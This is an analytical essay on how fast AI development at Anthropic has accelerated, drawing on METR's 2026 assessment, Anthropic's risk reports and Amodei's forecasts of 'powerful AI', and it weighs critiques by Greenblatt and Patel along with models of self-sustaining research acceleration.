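If AI were doing most of the engineering at Anthropic, the company should be improving its models faster. Chan and Huamani's wire story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Six weeks before the story, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had seen no sustained doubling of development speed attributable to AI. The two reports are compatible because the story describes the overall change in speed, while the system card covers only the change attributable to AI.

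The news agency was reporting a finding by METR, which had worked inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

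The central measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. "Twice as fast as a year ago" is a fair summary, although the older rate is an average over 19 months.

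Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR settled on about two, and said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

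METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. This allows a rough comparison with the system card. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level. For AI alone to have doubled the rate, the total would have to be 2.25 times the old one, which is well within METR's range.

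METR estimated the total acceleration, whatever its cause, while the system card covered only the part due to AI and whether a doubling had lasted. METR also had data on unreleased models, one of which finished training in September or October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors) that the system card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. That is compatible with 1.8, so both statements can be true. They differ mostly in which side of an arbitrary threshold they emphasise.

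That line matters for Anthropic's safety policy, and the company appears to have understated its progress. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

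In May, METR (2026) pointed out a smaller fault in Anthropic's previous risk report, in which the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Anthropic's numbers aren't necessarily inflated, because it has reasons to report low figures as well as high ones. A high figure for AI's contribution helps to sell Claude, while a figure below the threshold makes it easier to argue that the company's existing precautions are enough.

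Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would provide an analysis.

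METR's finding still deserves more weight than anything Anthropic has published about itself, because METR chose its own methods and had no shares to sell. The finding also surprised some sceptics. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who had correctly doubted the 90 percent forecast, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What a doubling implies about whole jobs

Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these reports were accurate and covered the whole job, it would be hard to explain why the models were improving only twice as fast.

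Amdahl's law offers one explanation. If AI makes a fraction p of the work 12 times as fast, and the whole goes 1.8 times as fast, then

1/((1−p) + p/12) = 1.8

which gives p ≈ 0.48. On this simple model, about half of what determines the pace at Anthropic, measured by the time it used to take, is still running at its old speed. Part of that half is presumably waiting for training runs to finish, which no engineer does by hand, so the model can't tell us what share of the engineers' own tasks AI has taken over.

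The factor of 12 is probably too high, because it comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR (2026) expects self-reported speed to exceed the value that AI adds. If the true factor were 3, p would be about 0.67, and AI would have sped up a larger part of the work, but by much less. Neither case looks like a company in which AI does whole jobs. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and METR warned that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much.

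The interviews and internal data support the same conclusion more directly. METR found that human researchers were still in control and that most of the speedup came from using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

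The weaker half of the Davos claim, that AI would do "most" of the work, could still come true at Anthropic in the 47 days left before 20 January 2027. AI may already be doing most of the engineering there if tasks that a person sets and then checks are counted. "All" looks very unlikely, since none of Anthropic's measured areas was at AL5 in August and METR still found people making the central decisions in October. For software engineers in general, even "most" looks unlikely by the deadline. Fewer than a fifth of the recent public pull requests in Amplifying's November sample carried an agent's mark, and even those may have needed a person to specify them, review them and decide to ship them.

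## Reading the forecast of powerful AI

An AI system that could do a software engineer's whole job would meet only part of the definition of powerful AI, which covers most fields in which people work at a computer. Amodei published that definition five months before the coding forecast. Between October 2024 and March 2025, he and Anthropic made at least eight statements about when powerful AI might arrive, ranging from saying it was merely possible by a given date to saying they expected it. As of 4 December 2026, the earliest of those dates has arrived and the latest is still four years away.

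### The six properties

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes powerful AI, a term Amodei prefers to AGI (artificial general intelligence), as a model with six properties. It might resemble today's language models or consist of several models working together. Most of the essay is about what could happen in the five to ten years after such a model exists, so a system could have all six properties before it had cured any diseases.

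The best-known property is intelligence greater than a Nobel Prize winner's in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Amodei's examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult codebases from scratch. The model would have to excel in several fields, so a famous proof would count only for mathematics. This is hard to test because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, programming or engineering, and laureates usually win for a discovery that took years and some luck, which nobody can reproduce in an exam.

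The model must also be able to use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It would order materials, direct experiments, give people instructions and make videos, all with more skill than the most capable humans. Taken literally, this is probably the hardest property to achieve, because Amodei required superior intelligence only in "most" fields but superior skill in "all of these tasks". A system that reasoned better than any biologist but edited video only as well as a beginner would not meet the definition.

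Powerful AI would also be autonomous. A user could give the model a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it would work alone as a smart employee does, asking for clarification when necessary. It would have to keep track of the goal, detect its own mistakes and ask only questions worth asking. In a second article, which Redwood Research published in autumn 2025, Greenblatt discusses this forecast and points out that it is unclear whether Amodei meant the model's working time or a person's. A model that works for a week at 10 to 100 times human speed does what would take a person 10 to 100 weeks. Even if Amodei meant a person's time, which is the easier standard to meet, a time horizon of one week at the usual 50 percent success rate would not be enough, because a smart employee would not fail half of such tasks.

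The model must be able to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. This is a fairly modest requirement, since much laboratory equipment already runs on software. The model doesn't need a body, and the definition doesn't require AI to replace plumbers or surgeons. Amodei added that the model could in theory design robots for its own use.

The remaining two properties concern running many copies of the model. The computers used to train it must be able to run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although this would not make a cell culture grow any faster. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people. The copies must be able to work on unrelated tasks or cooperate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. Cooperation requires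 them to divide up the work, share results and catch each other's errors, though copies with the same blind spots may miss the same errors.

Running millions of copies depends mostly on hardware. In November 2024, Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that companies were deploying thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of copies of a model. He expected computing clusters to be large enough for millions within two to three years, whether or not powerful AI existed by then. A developer could therefore meet this part of the definition with a model far less capable than a laureate.

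### What the government's list leaves out

In its submission to the White House, Anthropic listed only four properties of powerful AI: intelligence, the use of a remote worker's tools, the ability to work autonomously for hours, days "or even weeks", and control of physical equipment. It left out the millions of copies, their speed and their ability to cooperate.

It also lowered the standard in two places. The system's intellectual abilities need only match those of Nobel Prize winners, whereas the essay required them to be greater. This makes little practical difference, because no test could reliably distinguish a model that equals laureates from one that is slightly better. The second change matters more. The submission requires the system to be able to navigate a remote worker's tools, but no longer to use them better than the best people in the world, so a system that was brilliant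 at biology but only competent with a spreadsheet would meet the shorter definition.

A single copy that is slow and very expensive to run could satisfy the list alone. But Anthropic also told the government to think of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which implies many copies, and referred readers to Amodei's essay. Redwood Research reasonably argues that Anthropic's description and the essay's are similar enough that the forecast should be taken to mean roughly what the essay describes, and that anything else would be pretty misleading. The shorter list is still useful as an easier test, because if no system has all four of its properties, the forecast has failed under both descriptions.

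Neither list specifies what such a system would be able to do in the economy, so Greenblatt inferred three abilities:

- It could do all or virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would.
- In most relevant fields, it could do virtually all the research and development that a given company's staff can do remotely.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take over perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States at once.

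Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. This test is lenient, since any one of the three would avoid a clear failure. He thinks the first should be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The public might have to wait longer to judge it, because Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would exist, not that anyone would release it.

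In his list of three abilities, Greenblatt assumes that a country of geniuses can replace whole organisations. Amodei may have meant only that each copy is smarter than a Nobel laureate, and may think that research also needs the variety of minds found in a large company. In that case, AI could do any one job but would need a lot of human help to run a laboratory. Greenblatt rejects this reading because it doesn't fit the phrase "country of geniuses".

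### From the essay to the web page

Amodei mentioned a date only in passing in the essay, writing that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He then set the question aside and asked readers to assume that it would come reasonably soon. A month later, on Fridman's podcast, he said he could still imagine worlds in which powerful AI didn't arrive within 100 years. He thought such worlds were quickly becoming fewer, because he was running out of convincing reasons why it would not arrive in the next few years.

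He was more definite in January 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told the Wall Street Journal he was "relatively confident" that models would be better than almost all humans at almost everything in two to three years, according to TweakTown's *AI could surpass 'almost all humans at almost everything'*. In the same interview, Windows Central reports, he said he didn't know if it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". TweakTown's headline gave the timing as "in just 3 years", while Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* gave it as "Shortly After 2027", which is closer to what he said.

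In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from later that month, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He evidently meant the same thing as before, since in the same passage he called the resulting systems powerful AI and "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". Taken literally, though, "almost all humans" is a lower standard than a Nobel Prize winner, because a good professional is already better at the job than almost everyone else. "Most likely" could mean that the chance was above 50 percent, or only that no other two-year period was as likely. Someone who gives those two years 35 percent and spreads the rest over the following two decades could honestly use the same words.

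In February, after an international AI summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei wrote that AI would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The 2030 forecast is unusually easy to test because it gives a firm date with near certainty. It also assigns almost no probability to the scenarios he had described in November, in which powerful AI takes a century.

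In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic kept the weaker wording for the near dates, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But on its web page about the submission, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Changing "could" to "expect" and removing "as soon as" turned the earliest date into the expected one. The web page also narrowed "2027" to "early 2027".

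The web page attributes this expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei's essay does not say it. Greenblatt noticed the mismatch and called it strange. The most likely explanation is careless summarising, because someone who wanted to exaggerate would probably not have linked to a document with weaker wording. But Anthropic published the sentence under its own name, and Redwood Research still quoted it in autumn 2025 as the company's official prediction, so it is fair to hold Anthropic to it.

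On 10 March, Amodei gave later dates. According to the CFR transcript, he said "two years, three years, maybe four years", which means March 2027 to March 2029. His earliest date is therefore near the end of the period on the web page.

His confidence of 70 or 80 percent is hard to reconcile with the Paris statement. If he was 75 percent sure of powerful AI by March 2029 and 95 percent sure by the end of 2030, most of the remaining risk was a delay of less than two years. But at CFR he described a different failure, in which the technology stops improving at all. Someone who sees a 20 or 30 percent chance of that can't also be almost certain of success by 2030. He may have become less confident within a month, or chosen one of the two phrases carelessly.

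According to Greenblatt, Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like its forecast of powerful AI for early 2027. Greenblatt knew of nobody at the company besides Clark and Amodei who expected it that soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years, according to Fortune (2026).

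| Date | Statement | Words about timing | Implied window | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, essay | "could come as early as 2026" | From January 2026, with no end | None stated |
| November 2024 | Amodei on the Lex Fridman Podcast | Few convincing reasons against "the next few years" | No definite dates | None stated |
| January 2025 | Amodei at Davos, quoted by TweakTown | "in the next 2-3 years" | By January 2027 to January 2028 | "Relatively confident"; probably above 50% |
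| January 2025 | Amodei, essay on export controls | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | January 2026 to December 2027 | Above 50%, or only the likeliest two years |
| February 2025 | Amodei's Paris statement, published by Anthropic | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" | By December 2027 | None stated |
| February 2025 | The same statement | "almost certainly no later than 2030" | By December 2030 | Probably 95% or more |
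| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | From about October 2026, with no end | None stated |
| 6 March 2025 | The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | By January 2029 | Perhaps 80%, inferred by Redwood Research |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, web page | "we expect"; "late 2026 or early 2027" | About October 2026 to April or June 2027 | Above 50%, inferred |
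| 10 March 2025 | Amodei, CFR transcript | "two years, three years, maybe four years" | March 2027 to March 2029 | "70 or 80 percent" |
| September 2025 | Clark, reported by Redwood Research | Confirmed that the view was broadly unchanged | Early 2027 | None stated |

The web page and the export-control essay make the two firmest claims about 2026 and 2027. Both also call for government action, which seems more urgent if powerful AI is close. However, the submission and the Paris statement also call for government action, but use only "could" and "possibly" about the same years.

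### How likely the statements make early 2027

The submission and Amodei's CFR answer, four days apart, agree quite well about the longer term. Redwood Research's guess of 80 percent by January 2029 is close to Amodei's 70 or 80 percent by March 2029. One can estimate what each implies for July 2027, Greenblatt's deadline, by assuming that powerful AI can't arrive before the window opens and is then equally likely to arrive in any month until it does. The probability that it has arrived is then

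P = 1 − (1−q)^(t/T)

where q is the probability of arrival by the end of the window, T is the window's length and t is the time since it opened. For the submission, q is 0.8 and T is 2.3 years, counting from 1 October 2026. By 1 July 2027, t is 0.75 years, which gives P ≈ 0.41. For the CFR answer, q is 0.75, T is 2 years and t is only 0.31, so P ≈ 0.19.

These figures are rough, and they would be lower if the chance grew from month to month, but they show how much Anthropic's statements differed in March 2025. Amodei's answer implied about a one in five chance of powerful AI by July 2027, the submission about two in five, and the web page more than one in two. Greenblatt also found that the wording varied, with some statements suggesting more than 50 percent and others perhaps 25 percent. He settled on about 50 percent so that he had a specific forecast to test.

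### What would refute each version

If powerful AI arrives in October 2027, the web page will be wrong, because October is not early in the year, but the submission, the export-control essay and the CFR answer will be right. If it arrives in June 2029, the submission's unqualified forecast will also be wrong and the CFR answer will be off by three months, but Amodei could still cite what he said after Paris.

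If powerful AI doesn't arrive by July 2027, that hardly counts against someone who gave it a 25 percent chance, since they expected it not to arrive. A critic would have to argue that 25 percent was too high given what people knew in March 2025, for example because AI turned out to need several more years of progress along trends that were already visible. Someone who said "we expect" would have to explain why it didn't arrive, though a single miss proves little even against a 50 percent forecast, as Greenblatt acknowledges.

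In autumn 2025, Greenblatt himself estimated about a 6 percent chance of powerful AI by early 2027. The table compares his estimate with both readings of Anthropic's forecast, using the logarithmic score.

| Anthropic's assumed probability | Greenblatt's lead if powerful AI doesn't arrive | Anthropic's lead if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 bits | 3.06 bits |
| 25% | 0.33 bits | 2.06 bits |

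If powerful AI does not arrive on time, a reader who had trusted Anthropic and Greenblatt equally should favour Greenblatt by about 65 to 35 if Anthropic's forecast meant a 50 percent chance, but only by 56 to 44 if it meant 25 percent. If it does arrive on time, the reader's opinion should shift much more, to 89 to 11 or 81 to 19 in Anthropic's favour. The comparison somewhat favours Greenblatt, who had about seven more months of evidence than Anthropic did in March.

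Repeated failures would be more informative. If a forecaster correctly gives each of several independent predictions a 50 percent chance, the probability that all of them fail drops below 5 percent after five predictions. At 25 percent, it takes eleven predictions. But the statements in the table are not independent, because they are versions of a single forecast, so eight failures in 2027 would count as only one.

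Evidence can also count against a better-than-even forecast before its deadline, because powerful AI is unlikely to appear without warning. Greenblatt sketched how progress might look if Anthropic were right by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. In his sketch, AI makes research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and can do virtually all of their work by December. Powerful AI follows in March 2027. Anyone who thought powerful AI by early 2027 was more likely than not should have expected something like this, and should have lost confidence if it didn't happen. Someone who gave it a 25 percent chance would have expected slower progress in most cases, so they would learn much less from missed milestones. These milestones are Greenblatt's own. As far as he knew, Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions for early 2026 apart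 from Amodei's remark that AI might be writing essentially all of the code.

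## Testing the reasons for the dates

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that the timing of powerful AI deserves an essay of its own, and explained only briefly why he saw a strong chance of it coming very soon. He said more in his February 2026 interview with Patel. Put together, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems have become predictably more capable as developers have added computing power and data.
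2. Within a few years, models have moved from the level of a good school student to graduate and professional work.
3. Reinforcement learning now brings the same kind of steady gains as earlier training did.
4. AI that writes code helps developers build the next model faster.
5. A few more years of this will therefore produce powerful AI.

Researchers have measured the first step fairly well and parts of the next three. The conclusion is an extrapolation.

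### From measurements to a date

Amodei told Patel that he had held the same view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, mainly computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and a goal that a model can keep getting better at.

The data since then broadly support him. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, which means that models trained with ten times the compute have scored about 15 points higher. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two weeks before the coding forecast. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold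 a year since 2010, which at that slope corresponds to roughly 10 points a year.

A date also depends on whether limited electricity and capital slow the growth of compute, and on what score powerful AI would get on the index. Nobody knows that score, because no point on the index corresponds to the ability of a Nobel Prize winner.

The comparison with school and university is looser. Exams can test part of it, but a school grade isn't a unit of measurement, and the step from PhD student to laureate may be much larger than the step before it. Patel gave a good example of the problem. Three years earlier, Amodei had predicted models that would be hard to distinguish from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true, but he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't.

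Fortune (2026) similarly judged Amodei largely accurate about when AI abilities arrive and less accurate about their effects. Its example was the coding forecast, but it reported the timeframe as six to nine months when Amodei had said three to six. His record on abilities is therefore probably a little worse than Fortune thought.

Amodei said that performance in reinforcement learning is log-linear in training time, meaning that each doubling of training time improves performance by about the same amount. Other companies had published results showing this pattern for mathematics contests, and he said Anthropic saw it on a wide variety of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders mostly have to take his word that the pattern holds so widely.

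He also expects these gains to spread to tasks that developers never trained for. He points to GPT-1, which learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds, and GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet and did much better. This is an analogy, though a reasonable one. Patel relayed an objection, drawn from the AI researcher Rich Sutton, that if models learned as people do, developers wouldn't need to build special practice environments to teach them Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to provide variety, not to teach each skill separately. He admitted that models need trillions of words while people need far fewer, and that he didn't fully know why, but he guessed that the difference doesn't matter.

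The evidence that AI speeds up development of the next model has improved since the interview. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier, but this was only his impression. Patel cited METR's trial, in which developers felt faster with AI but were slower, and asked why no company had kept a lasting lead if its coding model helped so much. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that the gain had only just become large enough to matter. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is much better evidence that AI speeds up development, though it doesn't confirm his estimate of how much.

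AI's contribution to the research itself is less clear. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. METR also studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. But The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions. METR roughly estimates that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further one percent improvement, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

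In June 2026, Amodei wrote on his personal website that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for only another year or two. He had earlier told Patel that there was a 90 percent chance of powerful AI within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10 percent to events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half came from his doubts about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

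That doubt should be greater than 5 percent for the near dates. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes writing extremely good novels, and progress in coding, where a computer can run the tests, is the weakest evidence about this kind of work. He said that models already carry over much of what they learn from checkable tasks to others, but he cited no measurement. If a developer needed five more years to make models good at work that is hard to check, his ten-year forecast could still hold, but the one for 2027 would fail.

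### Learning on the job

Patel objected that models don't learn a job by doing it. He had tried for years to build AI tools for his podcast, and found that a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job at tasks like picking the best clips from a transcript. A human editor who starts at that level improves over six months by learning what the audience and the boss like, but the model doesn't improve.

Amodei had two answers. The first was that models may not need this ability, because they learn so much in training and can take in so much text at once. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, or fragments of text. He said users of coding agents rarely complain that the agent hasn't worked at the company for a year, since it can read the code base. His second answer was that Anthropic was working on continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning from its work, and had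 a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code base is already a written record of most of what a new engineer has to learn. This is a strong reply, because nobody writes down most of what a video editor picks up, and the same is probably true of a laboratory or a sales team. Even if someone recorded it all, six months on the job would take about 26 million tokens, assuming a million tokens per week. Patel added that models tend to get worse when given very long texts. Amodei called this an engineering problem, but also said he didn't know for sure whether existing methods would be enough for a country of geniuses.

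He named computer use as another obstacle. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, scores had risen from about 15 percent to 65–70 percent in 15 months. That is fast, but an assistant that fails a third of such tasks is far from the standard in Amodei's essay, which is the most capable human.

The objection shows that the near dates depend on an open research question, either whether models can do without learning on the job or how soon someone will teach them to learn that way. It doesn't show that powerful AI is decades away.

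### Slow adoption

Defenders of AI models often blame poor adoption when a model fails to change a business, an excuse Patel called "cope". An AI should be easier to bring into a company than a person, because it can read the company's entire message history in minutes, share what it learns with its other copies, and spare the employer the risk of a bad hire. Yet companies still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, and the simplest explanation is that the models can't do the work.

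Amodei replied that adoption takes time even when a product works. Individual developers and start-ups adopted Claude Code many months before large companies, though large companies can install it just as easily. A large company has to get approval from its lawyers and security staff, persuade managers to spend the money, and then train perhaps 3,000 developers. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". Fortune reports that this is also why he expected AI to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years.

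Both are partly right, and one can separate their explanations by looking at places where adoption is no longer a problem. At Anthropic, nearly everyone uses Claude and nobody has to persuade management. The work people still do there is therefore mostly work Claude can't do, and METR found in October that people were still making the central decisions.

Amodei also didn't use slow adoption to claim that powerful AI already existed. He told Patel that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it, and that "we don't have that now". So the dispute about adoption matters for when AI will earn trillions of dollars, but much less for when powerful AI will exist. Slow adoption would become an excuse if the dates passed and Anthropic then said that powerful AI had arrived but nobody was using it.

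### Buying a year too early

Patel then asked why Anthropic was buying less computing power than some competitors. A company that really expected a country of geniuses within a year or two should want the largest data centre it could get.

Amodei answered with a calculation. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company would have to order enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue long before it knew whether that revenue would come. If it committed to spending $1 trillion a year and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. With fivefold annual growth, it would earn $250 billion, a quarter of what it had committed to spend.

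Patel objected that real geniuses wouldn't need customers, because they could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei doubted that spending $1 trillion a year on computing power would bring much more than spending $300 billion. If all the money went into training, the slope Cunningham and colleagues use implies that the larger amount would add about 8 points on the capabilities index, half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That isn't negligible, but Amodei was right that the extra computing power does a company little good if it goes bankrupt first, and he asked what would happen if powerful AI came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

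The answer fits the confidence he stated in the interview, because someone can give the near dates even odds and still refuse to bet the company on them. He said his hunch that powerful AI would arrive in one to two years, or maybe one to three, was "more like a 50/50 thing". At those odds, a bet that destroys the company when it fails must double the company's value when it succeeds to break even. He was also unsure how soon revenue would follow, and said it might take one or two years or, at a stretch, five. If powerful AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in time and revenue then has a 50 percent chance of following quickly, the largest purchase pays off one time in four.

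It fits much less well with Anthropic's web page of March 2025, where the company wrote "we expect". When Patel raised that forecast with Amodei, he said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. A government that read the web page would not have guessed that the company thought a delay until 2028 was likely enough to plan its finances around.

Amodei also said that the industry was building what the forecast implied. He put its new computing capacity at 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, roughly tripling each year to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. But he was calculating in his head and extending a growth rate, so this is another extrapolation, not evidence that buyers share his dates.

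Anthropic's commercial interest in the early dates is a good reason to check them, but it doesn't refute them, and the measurements of compute and capability don't depend on it. Amodei, its chief executive, has also explained how a one-year delay could ruin the company, which he would be unlikely to do if he were interested only in promoting the early dates.

### Greenblatt's argument from trends

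In November 2025, Greenblatt explained his 6 percent estimate in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years, but he doubted it would arrive by early 2027, mainly because that would require progress far faster than existing trends.

METR's time horizon had been growing exponentially for years. If that growth continued, models at the end of 2026 would succeed half the time on METR's tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and 80 percent of the time on tasks that take 3 hours. These tasks are also easy to check. Greenblatt guessed that the horizon for ordinary engineering work inside an AI company was only half as long, about an hour and a half in October 2025.

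Suppose that AI can replace a company's engineers once its horizon on METR's tasks reaches three months of work, or about 520 hours. Greenblatt's figures imply a horizon of about 3 hours in October 2025. On trend, it would double 2.4 times by the end of 2026, reaching 16 hours. Reaching 520 hours would take 7.4 doublings. The horizon would therefore have had to grow about three times as fast as the trend to automate engineering by the end of 2026, as he thought Anthropic's forecast required. This test is lenient, because it accepts failure on half of the tasks.

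Greenblatt considered several reasons why progress might outrun the trend:

- AI could speed up AI research. He agreed that it would eventually, but estimated that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only around 70 percent.
- The growth of the time horizon could itself become steeper. To matter by the end of 2026, this would have to happen almost completely within the next two doublings.
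- Someone could make a breakthrough. He thought that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in automating software engineering came about once in ten years.

He had more sympathy for the argument that the trend was too recent to trust. A year and a half earlier, AI could barely do software engineering as an agent, and another year and a half of similar progress might be enough to automate it. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15 percent chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

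Even then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not. AI often takes more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. The last few skills may be the hardest to train, and a system that can do all the engineering still has to master research and most other fields. He thought the gap between automated engineering and powerful AI might be one to four years.

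Greenblatt was probably too cautious about the pace. By April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, though they still did badly at complex debugging. This suggests that AI passed his 16 hours well before he expected on some easily checked tasks, although the result isn't a time horizon. METR's estimate that the rate of progress at Anthropic had doubled was also above what he expected. It was below the threefold speed-up calculated above, but the two figures use different measures. These results don't contradict his argument about the gap between engineering and everything else, which doesn't depend on the trend.

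### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The near dates are most plausible if each model speeds up work on the next one so much that progress feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It means that AI progress would go on speeding up even if developers stopped adding people and computing power. They find that it happens when

r × e × c > 1

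Here r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to reach a given ability. The second factor, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index. The third, c, is the number of points gained for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

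They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. They take c to be 6.5, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute. So e has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

To see how close Anthropic was to self-sustaining feedback, they used the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff had reported for Claude Mythos Preview. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point raised productivity by roughly 9 percent. The feedback was therefore too weak to sustain itself, though they think it has been getting stronger.

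The 9 percent is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineers' work is only one input to research. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of training costs, according to one study. If engineers' work accounts for the same share of research effort, the figure falls to around 3 percent.

But the threshold could also be too high. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that estimate, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so the same 9 percent would be above it. The calculation can't settle the matter because its result depends on a disputed input. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

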